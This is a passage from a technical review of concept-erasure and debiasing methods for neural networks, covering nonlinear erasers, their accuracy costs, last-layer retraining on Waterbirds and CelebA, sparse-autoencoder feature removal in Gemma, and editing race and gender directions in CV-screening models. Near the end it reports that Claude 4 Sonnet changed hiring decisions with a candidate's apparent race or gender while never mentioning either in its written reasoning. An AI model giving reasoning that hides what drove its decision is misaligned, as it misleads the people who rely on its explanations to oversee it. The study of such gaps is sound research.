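2. It considers functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with gender, and keeps the ones that best track the original activations and any task labels. Their values become the input to the next round.

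The second step strengthens useful information that has become weak, so that the next round is less likely to discard it. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these rounds, erasure stalled before it had removed all the gender information.

Each round gives one point on a curve of task accuracy against attribute recovery. On Bias in Bios with BERT's original weights, gender recovery falls to roughly chance, while the best earlier method stopped about 8 points above chance. The last traces take the longest to remove. In the version without profession labels, reducing gender recovery from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

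A failed attack is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. After one single-network run, neural-network attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine reached around 80%. Once the second step compressed the activations, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the best result from ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines).

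LEOPARD (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*) is simpler because its edit is an orthogonal projection. It chooses which r dimensions to keep by minimising the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the groups. In the hiring example, the squared discrepancy is the average similarity between two women, plus that between two men, minus twice that between a woman and a man. With a Gaussian similarity, the discrepancy is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. The method works better after a linear eraser has equalised the groups' averages.

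MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, edits each activation separately, on the assumption that natural activations occupy a small, curved region of the space and that edits within it do less damage. In each round, MANCE uses a neural probe to find a change to the activation that would make gender harder to predict. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, and limits the step to 10% of the average distance to those neighbours. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the covariance step described above.

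A method from October 2026 uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give the decoder the person's gender along with the code. The encoder then has no need to store gender, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, gender),

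where λ sets the strength of erasure. The code is the erased activation.

### The cost on one dataset

The table shows results for Bias in Bios with BERT activations. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a small neural network as the attacker and measured the first five rows, which include two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers and measured the last three rows, including those for the competing method Obliviator.

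| Eraser | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 of 768 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

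Older methods lost about 25 points of profession accuracy when they removed nearly all the recoverable gender information. The autoencoder lost about 6, although it used no profession labels. Other attackers gave similar results against the autoencoder, with a support vector machine recovering gender with 54.3% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 56.8%. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method they ran, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

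MANCE++ was tested in 119 settings: 39 pair each of 13 language models with each of three attributes, and 80 use photographs. For gender in Bias in Bios, it brought the attacker to within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 models while losing at most 5 points of profession accuracy, which Obliviator did not achieve on any model. When the allowed loss in profession accuracy was 1 point, MANCE++ succeeded on three models.

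This comparison is less demanding than the one in the table. The attacker had one hidden layer of 128 units and trained for at most 200 steps. Avitan and colleagues also used the same 2,400 test biographies to pick the editing round in which the attacker came closest to chance and to report the result. Sampling error on that many biographies is about one point, so choosing among dozens of rounds makes erasure look more complete than it is. The paper's two summary tables are also inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within the accuracy limits.

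A good deal of information can also remain when an attacker's accuracy is near chance. If gender were unrecoverable, a classifier trained on the edited activations would predict each profession equally often for women and men. With the 50-dimensional version of LEOPARD, the attacker was only 0.6 points better than a constant guess, but the predicted rates still differed by a total of 0.29 across the 28 professions, about half of the 0.57 before erasure. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender correctly 57% of the time. The autoencoder also leaves some information behind. On two sets of tweets, a statistical test detected no dependence on the author's dialect in samples of 1,000, but in samples of 5,000 it detected dependence in 10 of 20 for one set and 13 of 20 for the other.

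The association between gender and profession does not by itself explain the large losses. The unedited classifier's predictions for women and men differ by a total of 0.57. Suppose their true professions differ by about as much. By the same reasoning as Zhao and Gordon's bound, a classifier that predicts each profession equally often for both groups must then be wrong at least 13% of the time. It could still reach 87% accuracy, which is more than BERT reached before any erasure. The rest of the loss must come from how BERT stores the two kinds of information, or from how the eraser removes one of them.

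### How much information perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit that holds for any eraser. If the edited activation h′ reveals nothing about the attribute Z, then

I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | Z).

The left side is the information, in bits, that h′ keeps about the original activation h. The right side is the uncertainty about h that remains once Z is known. The eraser's only input is h, so the information h′ carries about h equals its information about h and Z together. This splits into the information about Z, which is zero, and the information about h given Z, which cannot exceed H(h | Z). If an edited activation exceeds this limit by some number of bits, it carries at least that many bits about the attribute Z.

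For a binary attribute, H(h | Z) is at most one bit below the total information in h, so perfect erasure of gender might remove only one bit of information. The paper considers activations that take finitely many values, none of which occurs in both groups. It shows how to reach the limit when the two groups have the same list of probabilities in a different order. The eraser then pairs each activation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and gives both the same code. The paper hypothesizes that this condition is also necessary. When the lists differ, its method still erases the attribute perfectly, but it must assign some codes at random and keeps less information.

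An eraser can keep as much information as possible and still lose the task knowledge, as the hiring example shows. Among the women, 80% have nursing experience and 20% don't, and among the men the shares are reversed, so the condition holds. The optimal eraser gives code A to women with nursing experience and men without it, and code B to everyone else. Both groups get code A 80% of the time, so the code carries no information about gender. It keeps 0.72 bits, the maximum possible. However, exactly half of the applicants with each code have nursing experience, so the code doesn't help the hospital tell who has it.

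A different code is more useful to the hospital. It gives A to everyone with nursing experience and to three quarters of the men without it, and B to everyone else. This also hides gender completely and keeps only 0.40 bits, but treating A as "nurse" is correct for 70% of applicants. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, no code that hides gender can be more accurate. Without task labels, an eraser has no basis for choosing the second code over the first.

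The autoencoder's theoretical guarantee has the same gap. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code preserves all the remaining content, provided that this content is also independent of gender. In the hiring example, the content that meets this condition is whether an applicant is typical of their gender, which the first code records. To test what happens when the condition fails, they used artificial data with three factors and correlated one of them with the attribute to varying degrees. The attribute stayed hidden at every level of correlation and the two unrelated factors survived almost perfectly, but the correlated factor became gradually harder to recover as the correlation increased.

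### Does the cost depend on the trained model?

Akbari and colleagues compared activations from four language models on Bias in Bios. The trade-off between removing gender and keeping profession accuracy was similar for GPT-2 and BERT, while LLaMA-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept more profession accuracy at the same level of gender recovery. When erasure used profession labels, it caused only a mild loss on DeepSeek. They conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, and that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between the two.

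Simai and colleagues' figures only partly support this. With gender recovery at 56% to 57%, their autoencoder lowered profession accuracy from 80.5% to about 74% on BERT and from 84.8% to 76.3% on DeepSeek, so accuracy on DeepSeek fell further but remained higher. When they ran Obliviator on DeepSeek, profession accuracy was between 50% and 70%, depending on the version, and the weaker version did worse than it had on BERT. The models also differ in size, training data and number of dimensions, any of which could affect the result.

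Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning is cleaner because the architecture and dataset stay the same. Akbari and colleagues made this comparison using tweets. BERT had to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the attribute to erase was again dialect, standing in for race. With BERT's original weights, erasure without task labels noticeably reduced task accuracy. After fine-tuning on the task, the same kind of erasure preserved accuracy well. Fine-tuning had made the task signal more prominent, so the eraser gave it more weight.

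The data also matter when the model stays the same. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from the activations of DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis in tweets, and varied the association between dialect and sentiment. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and at the point where attackers could recover dialect with 55% accuracy. Sad tweets had the reverse mix of dialects.

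| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The accuracy loss rises from about 1 point to about 15. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of how strongly dialect and activations depend on each other. But the conflict in Proposition 1 would reduce accuracy even with perfect estimates, since the association between the labels grows from 0 to 0.6 across the rows. MANCE++ shows a similar pattern on photographs, again with a single model. It could erase 39 of 40 facial attributes while losing no more than 1 point of accuracy on the five least correlated attributes, but only 19 when accuracy was measured on the five most correlated.

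A direct test of the model's role would compare models that mix the same two kinds of information to different degrees. In September 2026, researchers experimented on six 254-million-parameter models that mixed information to different degrees, but they studied *unlearning*, which changes a model's weights so that it loses a domain of knowledge. The experiment cannot establish how separable a bias is, because knowledge domains are not biases and changing weights is different from editing activations.

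### When the remaining traces matter

For privacy, any trace can matter, because whoever receives the activations can train any attacker on them and may also be able to undo the edit. In an experiment by Simai and colleagues, a probe predicted toxicity from Qwen2.5-7B's activations with 86.8% accuracy. An edit that matched the mean and covariance of activations for toxic text to those for non-toxic text reduced the accuracy to 71.3%. After the researchers used the edit's formula to reverse it, a new probe reached 84.9%.

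For bias, a trace that survives removal matters only if later layers use it, and a successful attack does not show that they do. The developer can check by comparing the edited hiring model's scores for CVs that differ only in the name.

Training a new classifier on the edited activations is riskier, because it can learn to use traces that the original layers did not. But *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that fair outcomes do not always require complete erasure. With 250 dimensions kept, LEOPARD reduced profession accuracy from 79.5% to 70.1%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the profession fell from 0.84 to 0.13. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered accuracy by another 16 points and reduced the gap only to 0.082, so a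 developer concerned with fairness might reasonably stop at 250.

Nonlinear erasers are also hard to use inside a language model, because its later layers need activations of the original size and kind. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions. The autoencoder's code has 512 dimensions, and decoding it requires choosing a gender, which puts the attribute back. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's final activations with decoded ones, the text became unusable, mainly because of small reconstruction errors. Adding only the difference between two decodings kept the text fluent, but this steers the model towards a chosen value of the attribute instead of erasing the attribute. LEOPARD and MANCE keep the original number of dimensions, but Saillenfest and Lemberger (LEOPARD) and Avitan and colleagues (MANCE) tested them with newly trained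 classifiers, not with the language model's own later layers.

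## Image and text classifiers that rely on misleading cues

Classifiers are well suited to testing whether removing a direction fixes a bias. Every example has a correct label, and researchers can pick out the examples in which the misleading attribute suggests the wrong label.

### Four datasets and one measure

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the best-known test, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from photographs on new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

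The other three datasets follow the same pattern:

- In CelebA, the task here is to tell blond from dark hair, and the misleading attribute is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.
- In UTKFace, the task is to predict gender from a photograph of a face, and the attribute is age.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

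The association β is about 0.84 for Waterbirds, higher than in the chest X-rays. It is only 0.22 for CelebA because most women in the photographs, like most men, aren't blond. A classifier can still learn to rely on gender in CelebA, since 94% of the blond people are women.

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and attribute. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier had an average accuracy of 97.0% but a worst-group accuracy of only 63.7%. For CelebA, the figures were 94.9% and 47.8%.

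They then tried *group-robust training*, which keeps shifting weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. This raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. It worked only with strong measures against overfitting. Without them, the network could fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both kinds of training. The method also requires labelling every training example by group and training the whole network.

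### Projecting out a direction from one class

Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, tried to get a similar benefit without retraining. They edited BERT for the text task and, for images, vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens.

They started with one class, such as landbirds, and took the difference of means between its over-represented group (landbirds on land) and its under-represented group (landbirds on water). Both groups show landbirds, so the difference should mostly reflect the background. This is similar to the within-class direction in the hiring example.

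They projected out the result in two ways. For the one-vector version, they computed a difference at each layer for the class token, an extra token whose final activation the classifier uses. They picked the vector that worked best on validation data and projected it out at every layer and position. The full version used a separate vector for each layer and position, and removed each one only at its own layer and position.

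The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Where Gupta and colleagues tried vectors from two classes, it shows the better result.

| Dataset | Unedited | One vector | Full version | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.5% (89.4%) | 76.5% (94.1%) | 84.0% (92.5%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 64.8% (94.2%) | 62.2% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
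| UTKFace | 74.3% (84.5%) | 79.7% (88.2%) | 51.0% (74.4%) | 81.6% (85.9%) |

On Waterbirds, the full version closed about three quarters of the gap to group-robust training. Average accuracy also rose, so the edit can't have destroyed much of what the network had learned about birds. Vectors from the landbird class worked better than vectors from the waterbird class, which reached only 78.2%, possibly because the rare group's average was computed from 184 images for landbirds and 56 for waterbirds.

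On UTKFace, the full version lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.0% with vectors from the male class and 47.1% with vectors from the female class, about the level of random guessing. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. Age and gender both affect how a face looks, so the vectors for age may overlap with those for gender, and removing a different vector at every position could compound the damage. But gender also shows in the face in CelebA, where the full version helped, so this is at best part of the explanation.

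The MultiNLI results are unreliable. The paper gives the unedited text classifier a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% and an average of 94.9%, the same figures it gives for CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% and an average of 82.8% from BERT with ordinary training. Against that baseline, the one-vector version's 69.9% is a gain of 3.5 points instead of 22, and average accuracy falls by 3 points. For the full version, the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and an average of 73.0%, which is impossible because the average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

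The CelebA baseline is also doubtful. It matches, to the decimal, the figure Sagawa and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, but Gupta and colleagues edited a vision transformer. The 17-point gain may therefore compare two different networks. The Waterbirds and UTKFace results are firmer evidence, but they too lack a control that removes random directions.

The method also needs group labels to compute the vectors and to choose among them by worst-group accuracy. It saves computation, but a developer who has the labels can use them in another way.

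### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each class. They kept the activations unchanged and trained the new layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, this set had 133 images per group. They repeated the training on ten such sets and averaged the weights.

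Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, these results are about as good as those from group-robust training. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell by about 4 points on the image datasets and by less than 1 point on MultiNLI.

A new last layer can only use what is already in the activations, so the networks must have learned to recognise the birds and hair colours they had been getting wrong. A second experiment supports this. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the biased Waterbirds network reached 93.7% accuracy in its worst group, against 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background, and scored 38.4% on the ordinary test, reached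 94% on grey. They conclude that the problem lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always recover the useful feature. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, where the harder picture determined the label. When the digit also predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks ignored the harder picture and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the label well when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

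*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original last layer's heavy reliance on the cue to the usual penalty on large weights. If the background coordinate varies five times as widely as the bird coordinate, the classifier needs only a fifth of the weight on the background to move the score equally far. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 25 times smaller. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.

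In a simulation with a cue of this size that matched the label 90% of the time, the ordinary classifier used the cue for most examples and memorised the exceptions using random noise. Whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100%, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. Whitening requires no group labels, but it doesn't identify which direction is the cue, so it helps only when the cue is the attribute that varies more.

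Group labels still matter for retraining the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the original training set and the retraining set, and found that retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining set was more balanced. Some researchers had previously found that retraining helped even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, which seemed to suggest that fresh data alone corrected the bias. Methods that appeared to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

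A balanced set also corrects only for the groups it contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare group between training and test, and last-layer retraining did substantially worse on coloured digits. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

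### Reweighting a feature and deleting a direction

At the last layer, deleting a direction is a special case of changing the weights. If the layer computes the score v·h and the developer projects out the unit vector r, the new score is

v·(h − (r·h) r) = (v − (v·r) r)·h.

This is the score that the unedited activation would get if we removed the component along r from the weights v. Retraining can set the weights to any values, including larger ones for the task features.

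The difference matters when the cue and the task overlap. Suppose a network represents an image as

h = bird × (1, 0) + background × (0.6, 0.8),

where "bird" is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and "background" is 1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer has the weights (1, 2), so the score is bird + 2.2 × background. It follows the background and gets every bird on an unusual background wrong.

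Projecting out the background direction, (0.6, 0.8), removes the background and leaves bird × (0.64, −0.48). Bird can still be read perfectly from this, but the old weights give a score of −0.32 × bird, so the classifier now gets every image wrong. A retrained last layer could instead use the weights (4, −3) on the unedited activations, which cancels the background and gives a score of 4 × bird.

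A developer who deletes a direction and keeps the old last layer, as Gupta and colleagues did, therefore relies on the old weights to work with the edited activations. Retraining the last layer avoids this but leaves the background in the activations, where other classifiers can use it. This is an advantage if another task needs the background, but it doesn't help if the aim is to hide it. Developers can also delete directions from earlier layers, which retraining the last layer leaves unchanged.

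### Estimating the cue and the task together

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), Holstege, Wouters and colleagues combined the two approaches by deleting the cue's directions and then training a new last layer. To avoid deleting task knowledge, they estimated the cue's directions and the task's directions together.

*Joint subspace estimation* trains two logistic probes at once, one for the cue and one for the task, and requires their directions to be at right angles. It then works in two nested loops:

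1. It projects out the task direction and trains both probes again, until it finds no more task directions. What the cue probe finds at that point should contain little task information.
2. It records this cue direction, removes it from the original activations and starts again, until it finds no more cue directions.

A direction counts as part of the cue only if it predicts the cue better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the task. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) applies only the first test, so it can go on to delete directions that predict the task better than the cue.

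The table shows worst-group accuracy on versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the bird and background matched in training. They matched half the time in the test set.

| Share of matches in training | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3% | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 87.4% | 85.2% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 87.6% | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.8% |

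When bird and background are not associated, all the methods are harmless. When the association is 90%, LEACE is worse than doing nothing, and it harms the common groups. Accuracy was 61% and 79% for the two usual combinations of bird and background, and 91% and 95% for the two unusual ones, the same reversed gap as in the hiring example.

Joint estimation avoids this because it doesn't try to make the background unpredictable overall. On CelebA at 90%, it reached 74.4%, compared with 59.6% for LEACE and 55.3% without removal. On MultiNLI, where the cue in this experiment was "!!" at the end of the second sentence, LEACE did better, with 67.6% against 63.4%. The researchers suspect that training had mixed the cue and the task in BERT's activations. Joint estimation assumes that the two occupy perpendicular directions, which training doesn't guarantee.

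They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' check on a BERT classifier trained on data in which the "!!" cue never varied, so training did not encourage it to use the cue. Joint estimation left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, while the other erasers lowered it more as the association grew.

### Newer image models

Most of these results come from ResNet-50 and BERT. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with captions. On Waterbirds, an ordinary linear classifier on their activations had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% with CLIP and 67.4% with SigLIP 2. Training the last layer on balanced data raised this to 91.3% and 92.2%, so the finding about underweighted features also holds for these models.

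These models also seem to store objects and backgrounds in a fairly separable way. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds in 300,000 combinations and compared the activation for each combined image with the sum of the activations for its two parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, but 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Part of a high cosine may come from a component that all images share, which would not be evidence of separability. Despite SigLIP 2's high score, the ordinary classifier still relied on the background.

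Editing the activations has helped less than retraining. RoboShot edits them without using any labels from the dataset. It raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 58.0% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 54.8% for SigLIP 2 when the models classified birds by comparing images with text descriptions.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, removed many features across CLIP's layers instead of one direction. They trained a second network to break CLIP's computations into features that are rarely active, then found which ones mattered for images with water and which for images with land. They treated features that mattered for only one of the two kinds of image as background and replaced them with their average values. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of random features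 lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. The paper gives no results for birds on water, so it doesn't rule out that the edit simply made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird". That would change both figures in much the same way, but it would also lower accuracy for landbirds on water.

The hardest case is a training set with no exceptions, in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. The ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy then fell to 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2, and the training set had no examples from the rare groups for balancing a new last layer or computing a within-class difference. Zaazou and Thomas instead retrained the image model itself. They pasted each of several thousand birds onto many random backgrounds, averaged the activations for each bird, and trained the model to produce that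 average whatever the background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2, but the models lost some of their ability to recognise backgrounds. They note that this method wouldn't work for CelebA, because a person's hair can't be cut out and pasted onto a genderless face.

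## Recognising a social group versus stereotyping it in language models

Each classifier in the previous section performed one task, for which the misleading cue was never useful. A language model performs many tasks, and some of them require the attribute that the stereotype is about. For example, choosing a pronoun for Mary requires information about gender. If the model stores the stereotype and the attribute separately enough, removing only the stereotype would preserve its ability to do these tasks.

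### Removing a stereotype while keeping the group

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. Some lists contained first names to be labelled by race or gender, which tested whether the model recognises the group. Others contained professions with the same labels. A job title doesn't determine anyone's race or gender, so a consistent pattern in these answers is a stereotype. The researchers used 400 names, 50 for each combination of two genders and four races, and 41 professions such as nurse, engineer and sheriff. In another task, the model matched professions with levels of education, where some differences between professions are real.

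Before any edit, the model labelled 94.9% of names correctly by race and 87.3% by gender. To measure bias, Shan and Mueller compared the labels for each profession with a reference distribution, using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)].

P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. The reported values imply base-2 logarithms, so a profession the model always labels male scores 1 for gender, and one it labels male half the time scores 0. The maximum for race is 2.

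To find what to remove, they used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ, called a *feature*, is zero or positive. There are far more features than dimensions, but training penalises active features, so only a few are above zero for any one input. The aim is to undo superposition by giving each concept its own feature. Researchers guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Setting fᵢ to zero subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Unlike projection, this has no effect when the feature is inactive, and it keeps other features' contributions along dᵢ.

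Shan and Mueller chose features mainly by their effect on the output or by how closely their activity correlated with the group label. They measured effect as how much the probability of the model's answer would change without the feature, which they approximated with gradients. They set the top 100 features per layer to zero. They also tested features from the name task on the profession task, and vice versa.

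| Features removed | Chosen by | Name accuracy | Profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, from names | Effect | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, from names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race, from professions | Effect | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, from professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| None (gender) | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, from names | Effect | 88.0% | 0.644 |
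| Gender, from names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender, from professions | Effect | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender, from professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The best edit for race cut the bias by 34% and lowered name accuracy by 2 points. Choosing features by correlation made racial bias worse, and in one case also lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. How closely a feature tracks a group is therefore a poor guide to whether it produces the stereotype. Removing only the features that both methods had selected from the race–name task increased racial bias even more, nearly doubling it to 1.784, but left name accuracy at 95.1%.

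The best gender edit lowered average bias by only 0.042, and three of the 41 professions (cook, CEO and supervisor) accounted for nearly all of that drop. For most of the others, the gender labels did not change. The race edit had larger effects in both directions, lowering bias sharply for engineers and sheriffs but raising it somewhat for janitors and carpenters.

For education, removing the features with the largest effect on the output increased the bias by 75%, from 1.692 to 2.969. Shan and Mueller call the cause *prior collapse*. The edit removed knowledge about individual professions, so the model fell back on its most common answer, a bachelor's degree, whatever the profession. Before the edit, it chose a master's degree for counsellors 75% of the time. Afterwards, it chose a bachelor's 86% of the time and never a master's.

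Choosing education features by correlation worked better on average, lowering the bias to 1.172. But the model's rate of answering "doctoral" for lawyers fell from 100% to 43%. American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate, so the edit made the model less accurate about them. It is hard to remove people's assumptions about a profession without also removing knowledge of its requirements, because both involve the same education labels in this task.

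### How far the separation goes

It isn't clear what the removed features represent. The ones with the largest effects responded to dates, technical terms and programming syntax, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and attaches stereotypes to that.

Another explanation is that some of these features help the model write a well-formed list. Removing features chosen by effect raised the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, by 30% on average and by 71% for the gender–profession features. Removing race–profession features left only 74% of the labels valid, averaged over all the ways of choosing features. This explanation fits the best race edit less well, because that edit raised perplexity by only 3.4%. However, the researchers did not compare their edits with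 removing random features, so some of the reduction in bias may come from general disruption to the model.

They also tested the edits on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation. Removing gender–profession features chosen by effect raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, which implies that accuracy on the other 480 hardly changed, going from about 83% to 82%. The model relied less on the stereotype and resolved pronouns about as well as before. But every other way of choosing features did nearly as well on the 240 sentences, including methods that had not reduced gender bias in the lists, so this result is only weak evidence of which features carry the stereotype.

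The separation also depended on the format of the question. When the model had to write the label first, as in "Asian – Ming", every edit aimed at race lowered name accuracy and increased racial bias. Edits aimed at gender mostly reduced bias but also lowered name accuracy. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the best gender edits cut bias by about 24%, but the race edits that reduced bias did so by less than 4%. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on Llama models because the available autoencoders did not give usable features.

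So Gemma can lose part of a racial stereotype and still recognise the race that a name suggests, at least in one format. The edit removes up to 100 features per layer, which can involve thousands of directions across the network, and it removes different features from different inputs. The result therefore does not show that the stereotype lies along a single direction.

### Removing the group attribute itself

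Karvonen and Marks instead used affine editing to remove race and gender themselves from models that screened CVs. They estimated the race and gender directions from short synthetic texts. They then tested the edit on real IT CVs, changing only the details that suggest a candidate's race or gender.

With a simple prompt that included an instruction not to discriminate, interview rates for the groups differed by less than 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

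The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on a cue absent from the synthetic texts. The models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown or Emory, and editing the same race direction largely removed this preference. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5 points and Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1, both less than Gemma-3 12B lost.

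This approach suits hiring because the decision to interview someone should not depend on race or gender, so it doesn't matter for screening if the edit also makes the model worse at telling women from men. Other tasks need the attribute. In "Mary told John that she was late", only gender identifies who was late, and a doctor considers different causes of abdominal pain in a patient who could be pregnant. An edit that moves everyone to the same point between female and male could make the model worse at both tasks, and MMLU is not designed to detect this. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the attribute's influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the concept, but they did not test tasks that depend on it. The developer of the hiring model could apply the edit while it scores CVs and switch it off while it drafts replies.

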